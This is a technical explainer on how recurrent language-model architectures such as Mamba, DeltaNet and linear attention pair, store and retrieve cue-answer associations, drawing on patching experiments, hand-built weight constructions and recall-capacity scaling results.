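In a Transformer, the previous-token head links a cue to the answer that follows it, which requires a separate layer. Recurrent models mostly lack such a head, but nearly all of them contain a short convolution. Hand-built solutions, patching experiments and ablations indicate that this convolution performs most of the pairing.

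### One layer on A B C A

Take the text A B C A again, and a linear-attention layer with a convolution of width 2. The convolution replaces the vector at each position with a weighted sum of that vector and the one before it:

$$\hat{x}_t = w_0 \odot x_t + w_1 \odot x_{t-1}$$

Here $w_0$ and $w_1$ hold one weight per coordinate, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. After training, the layer uses the same weights at every position of every text. If the layer filters only its keys, with $w_0 = 0$ and $w_1 = 1$, each key encodes the previous token, while queries and values encode the current one.

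| Position | Token | Key | Value | Pairs in the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | A | none |
| 2 | B | A | B | A→B |
| 3 | C | B | C | A→B, B→C |
| 4 | A | C | A | A→B, B→C, C→A |

At the fourth position the query is A. The state holds B under A, so the layer outputs B.

This all happens in one layer because the convolution runs before the recurrence. An ordinary attention layer has no such step, so it needs an earlier layer to copy information about A to B's position.

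Fixed filters perform poorly on the full recall task, but they can pair each token with its predecessor because the two are always adjacent. The recurrence then retrieves the pair by content, however far back it occurred.

The filter has to keep the two tokens distinguishable. Suppose every coordinate gives weight $w$ to the previous token and $1-w$ to the current one. On A B C A, the final A's query matches the key at B's position with strength $w$, but it also matches the keys at positions 1 and 4 with strength $1-w$ each, because they partly encode their own token A. The layer returns B with weight $w$ and A with weight $2(1-w)$, so B outweighs A only if $w$ is above 2/3. With an even blend, the layer would repeat A. A model can avoid this by putting almost all the weight on the previous token, or by giving different coordinates different weights, so that some carry the current token and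 others the previous one.

### Versions of the short convolution

Fu and colleagues built the delay in H3 out of a state-space model. In this "shift SSM", the matrix $A$ only moves each stored input along by one place, so the state is a record of the last few inputs. With heads of dimension one, the layer computes

$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

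The inner part delays the keys and multiplies them by the current values to form the pairs. The diagonal SSM accumulates these products over the rest of the text, and multiplying by $Q$ reads them out. These are the same steps as in the table above.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, traces the convolutions in Mamba and gated linear attention back to this part of H3. Mamba's convolution normally spans four tokens and is followed by a nonlinearity. Its output determines what the recurrence writes to its state, where it writes and reads, and how fast the state decays. A pure shift would break Mamba, because the query would come from the previous token instead of the current one. Mamba-2 has separate convolutions for the input, for $B$ (the key) and for $C$ (the query), so it can shift only the keys.

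RWKV's version, called token shift, blends each token's vector with the previous token's in a learned proportion for each channel. The Based architecture puts its convolutions in separate layers that alternate with linear-attention layers, and this separation matters for interpreting patching experiments.

Allen-Zhu generalises the idea into the Canon layer, named after the musical form in which several voices play one melody with a delay. It adds a short convolution to the vector it started from:

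$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}$$

A model can have Canon layers at up to four points in each block: before the attention or recurrent module (A), after that module's input projections (B), before the MLP (C) and inside the MLP (D). The convolutions in Mamba and related models correspond roughly to point B, but they don't add the original vector to the convolution's output.

In a copying experiment with 500 tokens, a one-layer Transformer with RoPE needed a width of at least 128, while a two-layer Transformer and a one-layer Transformer with Canon layers both copied perfectly at width 16. Allen-Zhu explains that a single attention layer can copy without local mixing, but wastefully, by collecting most of the text at one position and leaving the matching to the MLP. The experiment shows that a convolution can replace the earlier attention layer even when softmax attention does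 the retrieval.

The exact weights seem to matter little. Canon layers with fixed random weights still brought clear improvements, but a plain average, with the same weight for every coordinate, could make a model worse. This fits the calculation above, because random weights differ between coordinates, so the model can tell the current token from the previous one, which it can't do with a plain average.

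Canon layers also help when a cue is longer than the filter. In one of Allen-Zhu's synthetic tasks, the model has to follow a chain of links between items, and each link is 10 to 14 tokens long. A Transformer with RoPE failed completely, while the same model with Canon layers accurately followed chains of 16 links. The filter spans only four tokens, but the layers repeat throughout the network, and attention can connect more distant tokens once each token carries information about those near it. Canon layers should also help with names in real text, which are often several tokens long.

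### An exact solution for Mamba

The simple shift in the worked example doesn't work for Mamba because Mamba uses one convolution for both writing and reading. In *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba*, Huang, Sarabia and colleagues (2025) found explicit weights that let a single Mamba layer solve MQAR for any list of pairs without using Mamba's multiplicative gate.

Their construction gives every token its own axis. Cues have length 2 and answers have length 1. The convolution, with its nonlinearity simplified to a cut-off at zero, is

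$$\hat{x}_t = \max(0,\; x_{t-1} + 2x_t - 1)$$

When an answer follows its cue, both have strength 1 in the output, so the answer's position now holds the pair. When the next cue follows that answer, the cue has strength 3 and the answer has strength 1 − 1 = 0. This subtraction prevents the answer from being paired with the wrong cue.

The recurrent state is a matrix with one column per cue and no decay. Each position scales its vector by the strength of the cue that vector contains, then writes the result into that cue's column. The table shows the text A p B q A, where A and B are cues and p and q are their answers.

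| Position | Token | After the convolution | Added to A's column | Added to B's column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3A | 9A | – |
| 2 | p | A + p | A + p | – |
| 3 | B | 3B | – | 9B |
| 4 | q | B + q | – | B + q |
| 5 | A | 3A | 9A | – |

At position 5 the layer reads A's column with strength 3. The column contains 19A + p, so the result is 57A + 3p. The output layer compares this only with the possible answers, and p scores 3 while q scores 0. MQAR also places random answer tokens between the queries, but they do no harm because a vector without a cue writes to no column. If two queries are adjacent, the earlier one is mixed into the later one's vector, but only at a third of its strength.

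Huang and colleagues give similar constructions for Mamba-2 and for a Mamba layer with S4D as its input-independent recurrence. The table lists the sizes these constructions need, up to constant factors, for $\kappa$ cues and a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens.

| Recurrence | Width | State entries per channel | Needs the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | $\kappa \log \lvert V\rvert$ | 1 | yes |
| Mamba | $\kappa + \log \lvert V\rvert$ | $\kappa$ | no |
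| Mamba-2 | $\log\kappa + \log \lvert V\rvert$ | $\log\kappa$ | no |

The S4D result is the most surprising, because input-dependence is supposed to be Mamba's main advantage. Before its compression step, the construction has one coordinate for each cue-answer pair. Cues and answers each activate all the coordinates that include them. The convolution keeps only the coordinate that both activate, the S4D recurrence adds these up over the text, and at the query the gate selects the coordinates that belong to the current cue. A width-2 convolution and a gate can therefore make up for a recurrence that treats every token alike, though this takes a much wider model.

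The small figures for Mamba-2 rely on vectors that are only nearly perpendicular, so each stored pair adds a little interference. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the construction can fail when many cues share one answer. It also cannot work for arbitrarily long lists, because recording $\kappa$ arbitrary answers takes $\kappa \log_2 |V|$ bits, which eventually exceeds what a state of that size can hold at fixed precision.

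They also trained models of many sizes on sequences of 100 tokens with 4 to 32 cues, and kept the best of seven runs for each. The predicted widths separated the models that reached 100% accuracy from the rest reasonably well. For Mamba-2, however, they set the number of state entries per channel to $8\ln\kappa$, which is about 28 for 32 cues. The test therefore provides little evidence about lists long enough for $8\ln\kappa$ to be much smaller than the number of cues, $\kappa$.

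MQAR is easier than copying in ordinary text because its cues and answers come from separate sets and each cue has one answer. In the sequence A B C A, every token is both the answer to the token before it and the cue for the one after it, so Huang and colleagues give each token two sets of coordinates, one for each role. The model must also replace a cue's old successor when a new one appears. In standard Mamba, the input sets a separate forgetting rate for each channel, but each channel holds part of every cue's answer. Huang and colleagues changed the layer so that the input sets the rate for each column of the state, which lets the model erase one cue's answer and keep the others. With this change, a single layer provably solves the full induction task, in which the model must always give the most recent successor. In tests with vocabularies of 5 to 80 tokens, the modified layer matched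 or outperformed standard Mamba at every size.

These proofs show that one layer has the parts it needs for induction-like copying. Huang and colleagues present their weights as possible solutions and do not claim that training finds them.

### Patching small trained models

To see what models actually learn in training, Aryaman Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models of seven architectures on about 100,000 sequences of their 32-pair recall task. For each architecture they tried widths from 16 to 256 and a range of learning rates, and they penalised errors only on the final answer.

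They then corrupted the cue and restored the original activation at one position between the two layers. Recovery from restoring the answer token is the pattern of an induction head. Recovery from restoring the query indicates that the first layer retrieves the answer directly, and recovery from restoring the cue indicates that the second layer does.

The table gives the probability of the correct answer, in percent, at width 256.

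| Model | Intact | Cue corrupted | Restored at cue | Restored at answer | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

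A model that has lost the cue would still score about 3% by guessing among the 32 listed answers. BaseConv and H3 barely learned the task, so their results can't be used to infer a mechanism. The other models split clearly into two groups. After one layer, attention and Based have the pair at the answer token, while Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena already have the answer at the query.

DeltaNet did best at width 64, with 85.3%, but fell to 55.5% at width 128 and recovered at 256. This dip suggests a training problem more than an architectural limit, so small differences between the recurrent models deserve little weight.

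Results from one-layer models confirm this interpretation for Mamba. At width 256, one-layer Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy, compared with 91.25% for two layers, while one-layer attention failed. One-layer Based also failed, because it consists of only a convolution and so cannot retrieve a pair from far back.

This difference in packaging could explain the contrast between Based and Mamba even if both models do the same thing. The patch acts at the boundary between layers. In Based, this boundary separates the convolution from the linear attention, so the patch can reach a pair that the convolution forms. Mamba has its convolution and recurrence in the same layer, so the same patch would miss a pair formed between them.

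Aryaman Arora and colleagues meant to give only attention absolute position embeddings, which encode each token's index, but accidentally gave them to every architecture. When they removed the embeddings, the recurrent models generally improved, so the table probably understates their performance. Attention's accuracy fell from 100% to 5.6%, presumably because it had no other way to find the previous token.

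### Inside Mamba's layer

To test whether the convolution pairs each token with its predecessor, Aryaman Arora and colleagues varied its width. Mamba learned the task with filters of four, three and two tokens. It failed with a one-token filter, which can only rescale the current token, and with no convolution at all. This is what one would expect if the layer needs only the previous token. Based's performance also collapsed when they replaced its short filter with a long one like Hyena's. But a short convolution is not sufficient, because Hyena also has one and still performed poorly.

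They then patched inside the layer, corrupting the cue as before but restoring the convolution's output at a single position, before the recurrence acted on it. Ten of their Mamba models had learned the task well enough to analyse. If these models worked like the induction circuit, restoring the convolution's output at the answer token would recover the answer.

This happened in only one of the ten models, which had width 32 and did its pairing in the second layer. In the other nine, information about a cue reached the recurrence from the position of the next cue. In the list A 2 C 4 B 3, for example, the information about A came from the position of C. This is possible because the filter is four tokens wide, so at C it covers C, 2, A and the token before A. Aryaman Arora and colleagues call this arrangement unusual but conclude that Mamba still performs induction, because it associates the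 tokens in one stage and retrieves the association in another.

This mechanism is not an induction head as the original circuit strictly defines it, because in nine of the ten Mamba models the lookup uses a record of the cue that does not come from the answer's position. The functional criterion for an analogue does not require the record to be there. It requires only pairing, lookup by content and copying, with interventions to support each step.

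Mamba meets this criterion fairly well. Restoring the convolution's output shows that the model needs the cue's information at one particular position, and that the corrupted cue does no damage at other positions. The lookup must be by content, since the cues are random and the query can target any of the 32. The information must travel from that position to the query through the recurrence, because nothing else in the layer reaches that far.

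The evidence that the next cue's position also holds the answer is less direct, because Aryaman Arora and colleagues corrupted and restored only the cue. But the recurrence adds a separate product to the state for each position, so, ignoring decay, it can tie the cue A to its answer 2 only if one position's vector contains both. If A enters the state from the position of the next cue, C, then 2 almost certainly does too. Corrupting the answer instead of the cue would test this.

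Mamba learned the task even with a two-token filter, which cannot reach from C back to A. Those models must pair tokens somewhere else, most likely at the answer token, as in the textbook circuit. So the place where Mamba pairs tokens seems to depend on how far its filter reaches, but in either case the filter must reach back at least one token.

The trained models also differ from the weights that Huang and colleagues constructed to prove that a solution exists. Both solutions use one layer, pair tokens with a convolution and look them up with a recurrence. In the constructed weights, the convolution uses subtraction to remove an answer's trace from the next cue's position, whereas the trained models mostly use the combination of answer and next cue that this subtraction suppresses.

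The question remains open for DeltaNet. Restoring the query shows that its first layer does the retrieval, but Aryaman Arora and colleagues patched inside the layer only for Mamba. Pretrained Mamba models show evidence of a similar shift between neighbouring tokens.

### When the cue and the answer are not adjacent

Real text is less regular than a recall list. Given "Ana ordered the soup and Ben the rice", a model should be able to identify who gets the soup, even if several words separate the dish from the person. Aryaman Arora and colleagues designed Associative Treecall to test recall when the distance between cue and answer varies.

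They generate each sequence from a random grammar, a set of rules that each replace a symbol with a string of symbols, applied until only tokens remain. The last item each rule produces is a token, which is the parent of the rule's other items. The query is a token, and the correct answer is its parent. Because the items in between can expand into strings of different lengths, the parent can be one position after its child or many. If a token occurs more than once, the query refers to the last occurrence.

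Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every width. Patching showed largely the same division between the models as before. After the first layer, Attention and Based held the pair at the answer token, as did BaseConv, which learned the task this time. The remaining models mostly retrieved directly.

Removing Mamba's convolution produced the main difference. This had made the task unlearnable on the recall lists, but on Associative Treecall, Mamba without the convolution still reached 93.4% at width 256, below its score with the convolution but above Based (92.2%) and BaseConv (89.7%). Restoring the answer token between the layers of this model recovered most of the performance. The model had learned the two-layer arrangement found in attention models, with its first layer's recurrence carrying the cue to the answer's position and its second layer looking up the pair.

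So Mamba's recurrence can perform the previous-token head's function when the convolution is missing. It is less clear why it does so on Associative Treecall and not on the recall lists. Aryaman Arora and colleagues point to the varying distances in Associative Treecall, for which a fixed filter is ill suited. But the tasks also differ in vocabulary size, with 20 tokens in Associative Treecall and 8,192 in the recall lists. A recurrence may learn to carry one of 20 tokens forward more easily than one of thousands. Testing Associative Treecall with a large vocabulary, or the recall lists with a small one, could separate the two explanations.

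Some of the accuracy on Associative Treecall also comes from knowing the grammar. Certain tokens are more likely than others to be a given token's parent, and accuracy stayed well above zero after the cue was removed. Aryaman Arora and colleagues also withheld a fifth of the possible query–answer combinations from training. Every architecture was much less accurate on the withheld combinations. Attention at width 256 scored 95.6% on familiar combinations and 68.1% on new ones. Mamba relied on memorised combinations more than the others did, but was still more accurate than most on new ones. Patching pointed to largely the same mechanisms on both sets, so the models did not switch methods on new combinations.

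All the patching results so far come from networks of one to three layers, at most 256 entries wide, trained only on synthetic sequences with one query each. Language models have dozens of layers and learn from text in which exact recall is a small part of the task. In a model that deep, an earlier layer could pair each token with its predecessor even if every layer has its own convolution.

### Larger models

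Ablations suggest that short convolutions also matter in larger language models. When Allen-Zhu removed the built-in convolution from 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 models trained on 100 billion tokens, their performance fell to that of gated linear attention. The same happened on small synthetic tasks. Much of Mamba-2's advantage over gated linear attention therefore seems to come from its convolution, though these ablations do not show where the model pairs each token with its predecessor.

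In the next part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) extends the comparison to 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on one to two trillion tokens. The recurrent models all keep a built-in convolution, and half also have Canon layers at the other three points. The table gives the average score on 13 standard benchmarks. Both recurrent models are improved versions with the same parameter count and state size.

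| Parameters | Gated linear attention | Gated DeltaNet | Gated linear attention + Canon | Gated DeltaNet + Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 56.9 | 58.0 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| 3 billion | 63.0 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| 8 billion | 67.6 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.2 |

Gated DeltaNet leads at every size without Canon layers, but adding them almost eliminates its lead. Allen-Zhu infers that the delta rule, which is supposed to correct what the state already stores, may mostly make the last few tokens easier to access. If so, comparisons between update rules are unreliable unless every model has enough local mixing. However, the benchmarks mainly test knowledge and common sense, so equal scores do not show that the two rules store pairs equally well.

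Transformers also benefit from Canon layers, even though they can form previous-token heads. At 8 billion parameters, a Transformer with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer training tokens to match an ordinary one's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The Canon model also applied RoPE to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the convolutions may not account for the whole improvement. Allen-Zhu notes that two much larger open models have since adopted short convolutions. Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, applies them to its keys and values. Marin, with 535 billion, applies them to its keys, much like the smeared keys of Olsson and colleagues.

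Local mixing did not give the recurrent models reliable recall. Allen-Zhu asked each model for a person's year of birth, stated earlier in the prompt. With no other text in the prompt, the models were almost perfect. With 500 tokens of unrelated text added, the recurrent models scored between 72% and 98%, while the Transformers stayed at 99.5% or above. With 2,000 tokens, no recurrent model scored above 73%, although all of them had trained on longer texts. Lindqvist and Orvieto likewise find that linear-attention language models are particularly weak at retrieving what followed an earlier match, although they can learn to do this when trained on it directly. The models in Allen-Zhu's test could evidently connect a name with a year in a short prompt, so their errors on longer prompts probably come from storing the pair or finding it again.

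## Storing and reading pairs in a fixed-size state

Once a layer has paired a cue with its answer, it has to store the pair and later read it back. Softmax attention keeps each pair in its own place in the KV cache, but a recurrent state stores all pairs in the same entries, so every write can disturb the pairs already stored. Recurrent architectures differ mostly in how they limit this disturbance.

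### Why stored pairs interfere

Plain linear attention adds one matrix $k_i v_i^\top$ to the state for each pair. If all keys have length one, reading the state with the key $k_1$ gives

$$S^\top k_1 = v_1 + \sum_{i \neq 1} (k_i^\top k_1)\, v_i$$

The layer returns the right answer plus every other stored answer, each weighted by the overlap of its key with $k_1$.

The keys $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ have a dot product of 0.6. After writing both pairs, the layer returns $v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$ for $k_1$ and $v_2 + 0.6\,v_1$ for $k_2$. The correct value has the larger weight in both cases, so a model that picks the best-matching token would answer correctly. With dozens of overlapping keys, the unwanted values can add up to more than the correct one.

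Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) pointed out in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that interference disappears only if the keys are orthogonal, and that $d$-dimensional keys allow at most $d$ orthogonal directions. They concluded that storing more than $d$ pairs leads to retrieval errors. These errors affect the returned vector, but a language model only has to pick the right token, which it can often do from a noisy vector, so the number of usable pairs can be well above $d$.

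### The update rules

The rules below all read the state in the same way, as $S_t^\top q_t$, and differ in how they change it at each token. The simplest is the additive rule of plain linear attention:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$$

This rule never erases anything, so old pairs keep their full strength, but interference grows with every write. The rule also handles changed values badly. If a program sets x to 3 and later to 5, the state holds both values under the same key at equal strength, and nothing marks 5 as the current one.

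Fixed decay shrinks the old state before each write:

$$S_t = \mathrm{Diag}(\alpha)\, S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$$

Here $\alpha$ holds one number between 0 and 1 for each row of the state, and each row corresponds to one coordinate of the keys. This rule, which RWKV-5 uses, gives recent answers more weight than old ones and limits the build-up of interference, but it erases pairs according to their age, regardless of their importance. With a decay of 0.99 per token, a pair falls to half its strength after 69 tokens and to less than 0.01% after 1,000.

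Gated linear attention computes the decay from the current input, so $\alpha$ becomes $\alpha_t$. The model can keep $\alpha_t$ close to 1 while it reads filler and lower it when earlier material stops mattering. Mamba-2 uses a single decay per head, which weakens all the pairs in that head equally. Separate decays for each row are more selective, but they can erase one pair and spare the others only if that pair's key uses some rows that the other keys mostly don't. Huang and colleagues needed this arrangement for their exact solution to the induction task.

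Mamba sets its decay through a step size $\Delta_t$, which it computes from the input. An entry of the state shrinks by a factor $e^{-\lambda \Delta_t}$ at each token, where $\lambda$ is fixed after training. Huang and colleagues proved that the influence of token $j$ on the state at time $t$ falls in proportion to

$$\exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{r=j+1}^{t} \Delta_r\Big)$$

Influence therefore still decays exponentially in general, but the model can almost stop the decay by choosing step sizes close to zero. They tested this on sequences of 50 random tokens, where the model had to remember the fifth. They removed the convolution and the gate, and gave the model each token's position. Mamba scored 100%, while S4D, whose decay is fixed, scored 8%. In the trained Mamba models, the decay factor was mostly near 0 before the target token and mostly near 1 from that token on, so the model cleared its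 state and then preserved it.

The same step size also scales what Mamba writes. A step near zero preserves the old contents but adds little of the current token, while a large step stores the token and, unless $\lambda$ is very small, erases most of what the entry held.

The delta rule erases by content. Schlag and colleagues brought it into linear attention from an error-correcting rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. The layer first reads out what the state currently returns for the new key, $v_t^{\text{old}} = S_{t-1}^\top k_t$, and then writes a correction:

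$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t\,(v_t - v_t^{\text{old}})^\top$$

The write strength $\beta_t$ depends on the input and ranges from 0, which leaves the state unchanged, to 1, which fully replaces the old answer with the new one. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), a review of this family of models, describes the rule as writing only the difference between the target and what the memory already returns. If a pair comes up again unchanged, the layer writes almost nothing. If x changes from 3 to 5, the layer removes the 3.

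In the example with two keys, the state returns $0.6\,v_1$ for $k_2$ before the second write. With full write strength, the layer therefore stores $v_2 - 0.6\,v_1$ under $k_2$, and reading $k_2$ now gives exactly $v_2$. But reading $k_1$ gives

$$v_1 + 0.6\,(v_2 - 0.6\,v_1) = 0.64\,v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$$

The older pair is retrieved less clearly than under the additive rule, which returned $v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$. The weight on the correct value, $v_1$, now exceeds the weight on $v_2$ by only 0.04, down from 0.4.

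*Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) helps explain this by showing that each write is one step of gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert S^\top k_t - v_t\rVert^2$. That error involves only the current pair, so the update can weaken earlier ones. Pairs whose keys are at right angles to the new key are unchanged, and the rest lose strength in proportion to the square of their overlap with it. In the example, the older pair had an overlap of 0.6 and lost 36% of its strength.

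Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention first shrink the old state and then apply the delta rule to what remains. With $\tilde S_t$ for the shrunken state, the update is

$$S_t = \tilde S_t + \beta_t\, k_t\,\big(v_t - \tilde S_t^\top k_t\big)^\top$$

Gated DeltaNet uses one decay for the whole head, $\tilde S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}$, while Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate decay for each row, $\tilde S_t = \mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1}$.

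The decay lets the model discard many stored pairs at once, for instance when a new document begins, while the delta rule alone could discard them only one key at a time. The delta rule lets the model replace the value stored for one key without waiting for the old value to fade. The table shows what each update returns for the two keys after the second write, with a decay of 0.9 for the updates that use decay.

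| Update at the second pair | Read with $k_1$ | Read with $k_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | $v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$ | $0.6\,v_1 + v_2$ |
| Decay | $0.9\,v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$ | $0.54\,v_1 + v_2$ |
| Delta, full strength | $0.64\,v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$ | $v_2$ |
| Delta, half strength | $0.82\,v_1 + 0.3\,v_2$ | $0.3\,v_1 + 0.5\,v_2$ |
| Gated delta, full strength | $0.58\,v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$ | $v_2$ |

With the gated delta rule, a read with $k_1$ now gives the wrong answer more weight than the right one. Kimi Delta Attention could avoid this by not decaying the first row, because all of $k_1$ lies in that row. With writes at half strength, the delta rule treats the two pairs more evenly, so weaker writes may help a model that has to remember a long list.

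### Sharpening the match

Another way to reduce interference is to make the overlaps smaller. Softmax attention does this with the exponential. Linear attention can approximate the exponential with a suitable feature map, the function $\phi$ that it applies to queries and keys. Yang and colleagues note that polynomial feature maps can make this approximation arbitrarily close, but closer approximations need more entries.

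Based stops at the second power. Leaving out a scaling constant, its feature map satisfies

$$\phi(q)^\top \phi(k) = 1 + q^\top k + \tfrac{1}{2}(q^\top k)^2$$

which are the first three terms of the series for the exponential. Scores of 8 and 2 become weights of 41 and 5, a ratio of about 8 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 without the map and about 400 to 1 with softmax. This is a modest improvement, and it depends on large scores. Scores of 1 and 0.6 become 2.5 and 1.78, which are closer together than before. A strongly negative score also gets a large weight, since squaring removes the sign.

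The sharper match uses more memory because the map expands a 16-entry key to 1 + 16 + 256 = 273 entries, which requires about 17 times as many rows in the state. Any state of that size would provide part of the map's benefit.

### Predicting how many pairs fit

With thousands of pairs, the total of the overlaps behaves much like random noise. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) used this approximation to predict how often a Mamba layer recalls the right answer. They analysed a simplified layer without decay, gate or nonlinearity, which amounts to linear attention preceded by a short convolution.

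Each unwanted pair adds noise equal to the overlap of two keys multiplied by the overlap of two answers. These products are small and can be positive or negative, so they usually partly cancel, and the total noise grows with the square root of the number of pairs. In the worst case they all have the same sign, and the noise grows in proportion to the number of pairs. The state size therefore has to grow linearly with the number of pairs to recall a typical list, but quadratically in the construction that guarantees success on every list.

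Write $D$ for the model's width, $N$ for the number of state entries per channel, $N_f$ for the number of pairs and $V$ for the vocabulary size. The probability of correct recall is then about

$$p \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{aN_f + N}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term is the strength of the right answer relative to the noise. The second is roughly the largest value to expect among $V$ random noise scores, one for each token that could win by accident. The constant $a$ is 1 for a single query and about 5/4 for MQAR, where random filler tokens between the queries add noise of their own.

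With 16 pairs, a vocabulary of 1,024, and 16 state entries per channel, the formula gives about 50% recall at width 28 and 98% at width 66. Doubling the list to 32 pairs at width 66 lowers recall to about 83%. Recall falls gradually as pairs are added, because each new pair makes all the others slightly less reliable.

Trained versions of the simplified layer followed this curve closely, and the dependence on vocabulary size held for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens. Koren and colleagues kept the best of several training runs at each size, so the curve describes how much a layer can store rather than what training usually achieves. Complete Mamba layers fitted the same curve with $a$ about half as large, but they fitted that value to the data rather than deriving it. In models with several layers, accuracy depended on the number of layers multiplied by $N$, so extra layers worked like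 extra state.

They also examined how a trained simplified layer stores its pairs. The raw state looks random, but when they multiplied it by the model's input and output weights, which translate between tokens and internal vectors, they recovered a table of cues against answers, with high values where the prompt had paired the two. They compare the state to a hash table, a data structure that computes a storage place from each key. Unlike in an ordinary hash table, the places overlap, which causes the noise. The recovered table is strong evidence that the simplified layer stores cue-answer pairs as the theory assumes, but it does not establish this for a full language model.

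How a layer divides its state into heads can also affect recall. Koren and colleagues found that sharing one set of values between heads reduced recall, while giving each head its own queries, keys and values improved it by enlarging the effective state. Mamba-2's heads share queries and keys but not values, an arrangement that matched the recall of a single head in the same tests. In pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, accuracy fell as the number of facts in the prompt grew, and the model with the largest state retained the most accuracy.

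### Measured capacity

Lindqvist and Orvieto measured capacity on MQAR for several update rules. Their basic model had a width of 64 and four heads with 16 × 16 states, so $S$ was 1,024. They split a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens equally between cues and answers and made each sequence six times as long as its number of pairs. Plain linear attention and DeltaNet learned fastest. The versions with decay learned more slowly but approached the same capacity of about 32 recalled pairs.

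They then varied the state size $S$ from 256 to 4,096 entries, and the number of recalled pairs stayed near $S/32$. With a vocabulary of 32,768, it fell slightly to $S/36$, which fits Koren and colleagues' formula, in which the required state grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Accuracy fell smoothly as they added pairs, which also fits the formula.

To separate the effect of state size from that of model size, one experiment held the state of linear attention constant while varying the width from 32 to 512, the parameter count from 0.27 to 4.4 million and the number of heads from 1 to 16. Recall mostly stayed near the same level, with exceptions mainly in narrow models with the largest state and some lopsided layouts with few heads. Adding parameters without adding state therefore did little for recall on this task. Each answer is one of 4,096 tokens and so carries 12 bits.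 By that measure, the models stored less than half a bit per state entry, far less than an entry could in principle encode.

The rule also held reasonably well at the scale of a language model. One layer of Lindqvist and Orvieto's 340-million-parameter models has eight heads with 128 × 128 states, or 131,072 entries, so the $S/36$ rule predicts about 3,600 recalled pairs. They trained single layers of this size on MQAR, gradually raising the number of pairs to 4,096 in a context of 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet recalled 3,442 pairs (84.0%) and linear attention 3,018 (73.7%). Eight heads with 128-entry keys have room for at most 1,024 keys at right angles to each other, so both layers recalled far more pairs than they could store without interference.

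For a layer of this size, the formula from Koren and colleagues gives about 67% with their constant for MQAR and 85% with their constant for a single query. Both measured values lie in that range. Lindqvist and Orvieto filled the gaps between queries with one fixed token instead of random ones, which should produce less noise than the MQAR constant accounts for. The agreement is encouraging for a theory of a simplified one-head layer, but the range is too wide for a precise test.

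### Copying with a single layer

Lindqvist and Orvieto also tested copying, where every token serves as both cue and answer. They trained single layers to read a random string and reproduce it. During copying, they froze the state and always supplied the correct previous tokens, so one mistake could not cause later ones. The layers copied about $S/30$ tokens correctly, close to the MQAR result, and this total varied by no more than about 6% between update rules.

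The differences were larger at the scale of a language-model layer, with 4,096 random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. The table gives each layer's accuracy, its accuracy with the decay switched off without retraining, and the share of key coordinates (rows of the state) that lose half their contents in less than one token. Each table row comes from one training run.

| Update rule | Accuracy (%) | Decay switched off (%) | Fast-forgetting coordinates (%) |
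|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 91.4 | – | – |
| DeltaNet | 90.4 | – | – |
| Gated DeltaNet | 88.0 | 88.0 | 0 |
| Gated linear attention, one decay per head | 83.7 | 83.7 | 0 |
| Gated linear attention, one decay per coordinate | 66.8 | 58.4 | 30.7 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 48.5 | 0.4 | 43.7 |

The two models with one decay per head learned to keep almost everything, so switching off the decay changed nothing. In the two with a separate decay for each coordinate, which should be more flexible, a large part of the state lost its contents almost at once. Almost all the other coordinates kept at least 95.8% of their contents over the whole string.

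This left gated linear attention with about 89 usable coordinates out of 128 per head, and Kimi Delta Attention with about 72. Gated linear attention copied one token for every 33 usable state entries, and Kimi Delta Attention one for every 37, so their poor scores are about what one would expect from a smaller state. Switching off the decay did not restore the lost capacity, because the rest of the layer had adapted to coordinates whose contents decay.

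The layers could also copy ordinary text, more accurately than they copied random tokens. Text is presumably easier to store because it is repetitive and predictable. Skill at predicting English does not explain the difference, because without an earlier copy to read from, the two text-copying models predicted only 8.1% and 11.9% of tokens correctly, less than half as many as models of the same size trained on language.

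### Where in the text recall fails

Two layers with the same total recall can forget different parts of the text. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's smaller copying models, the layers with a delta rule copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16. For plain linear attention and gated linear attention with one decay per coordinate, the ratio was 0.88, meaning they copied the beginning slightly more accurately.

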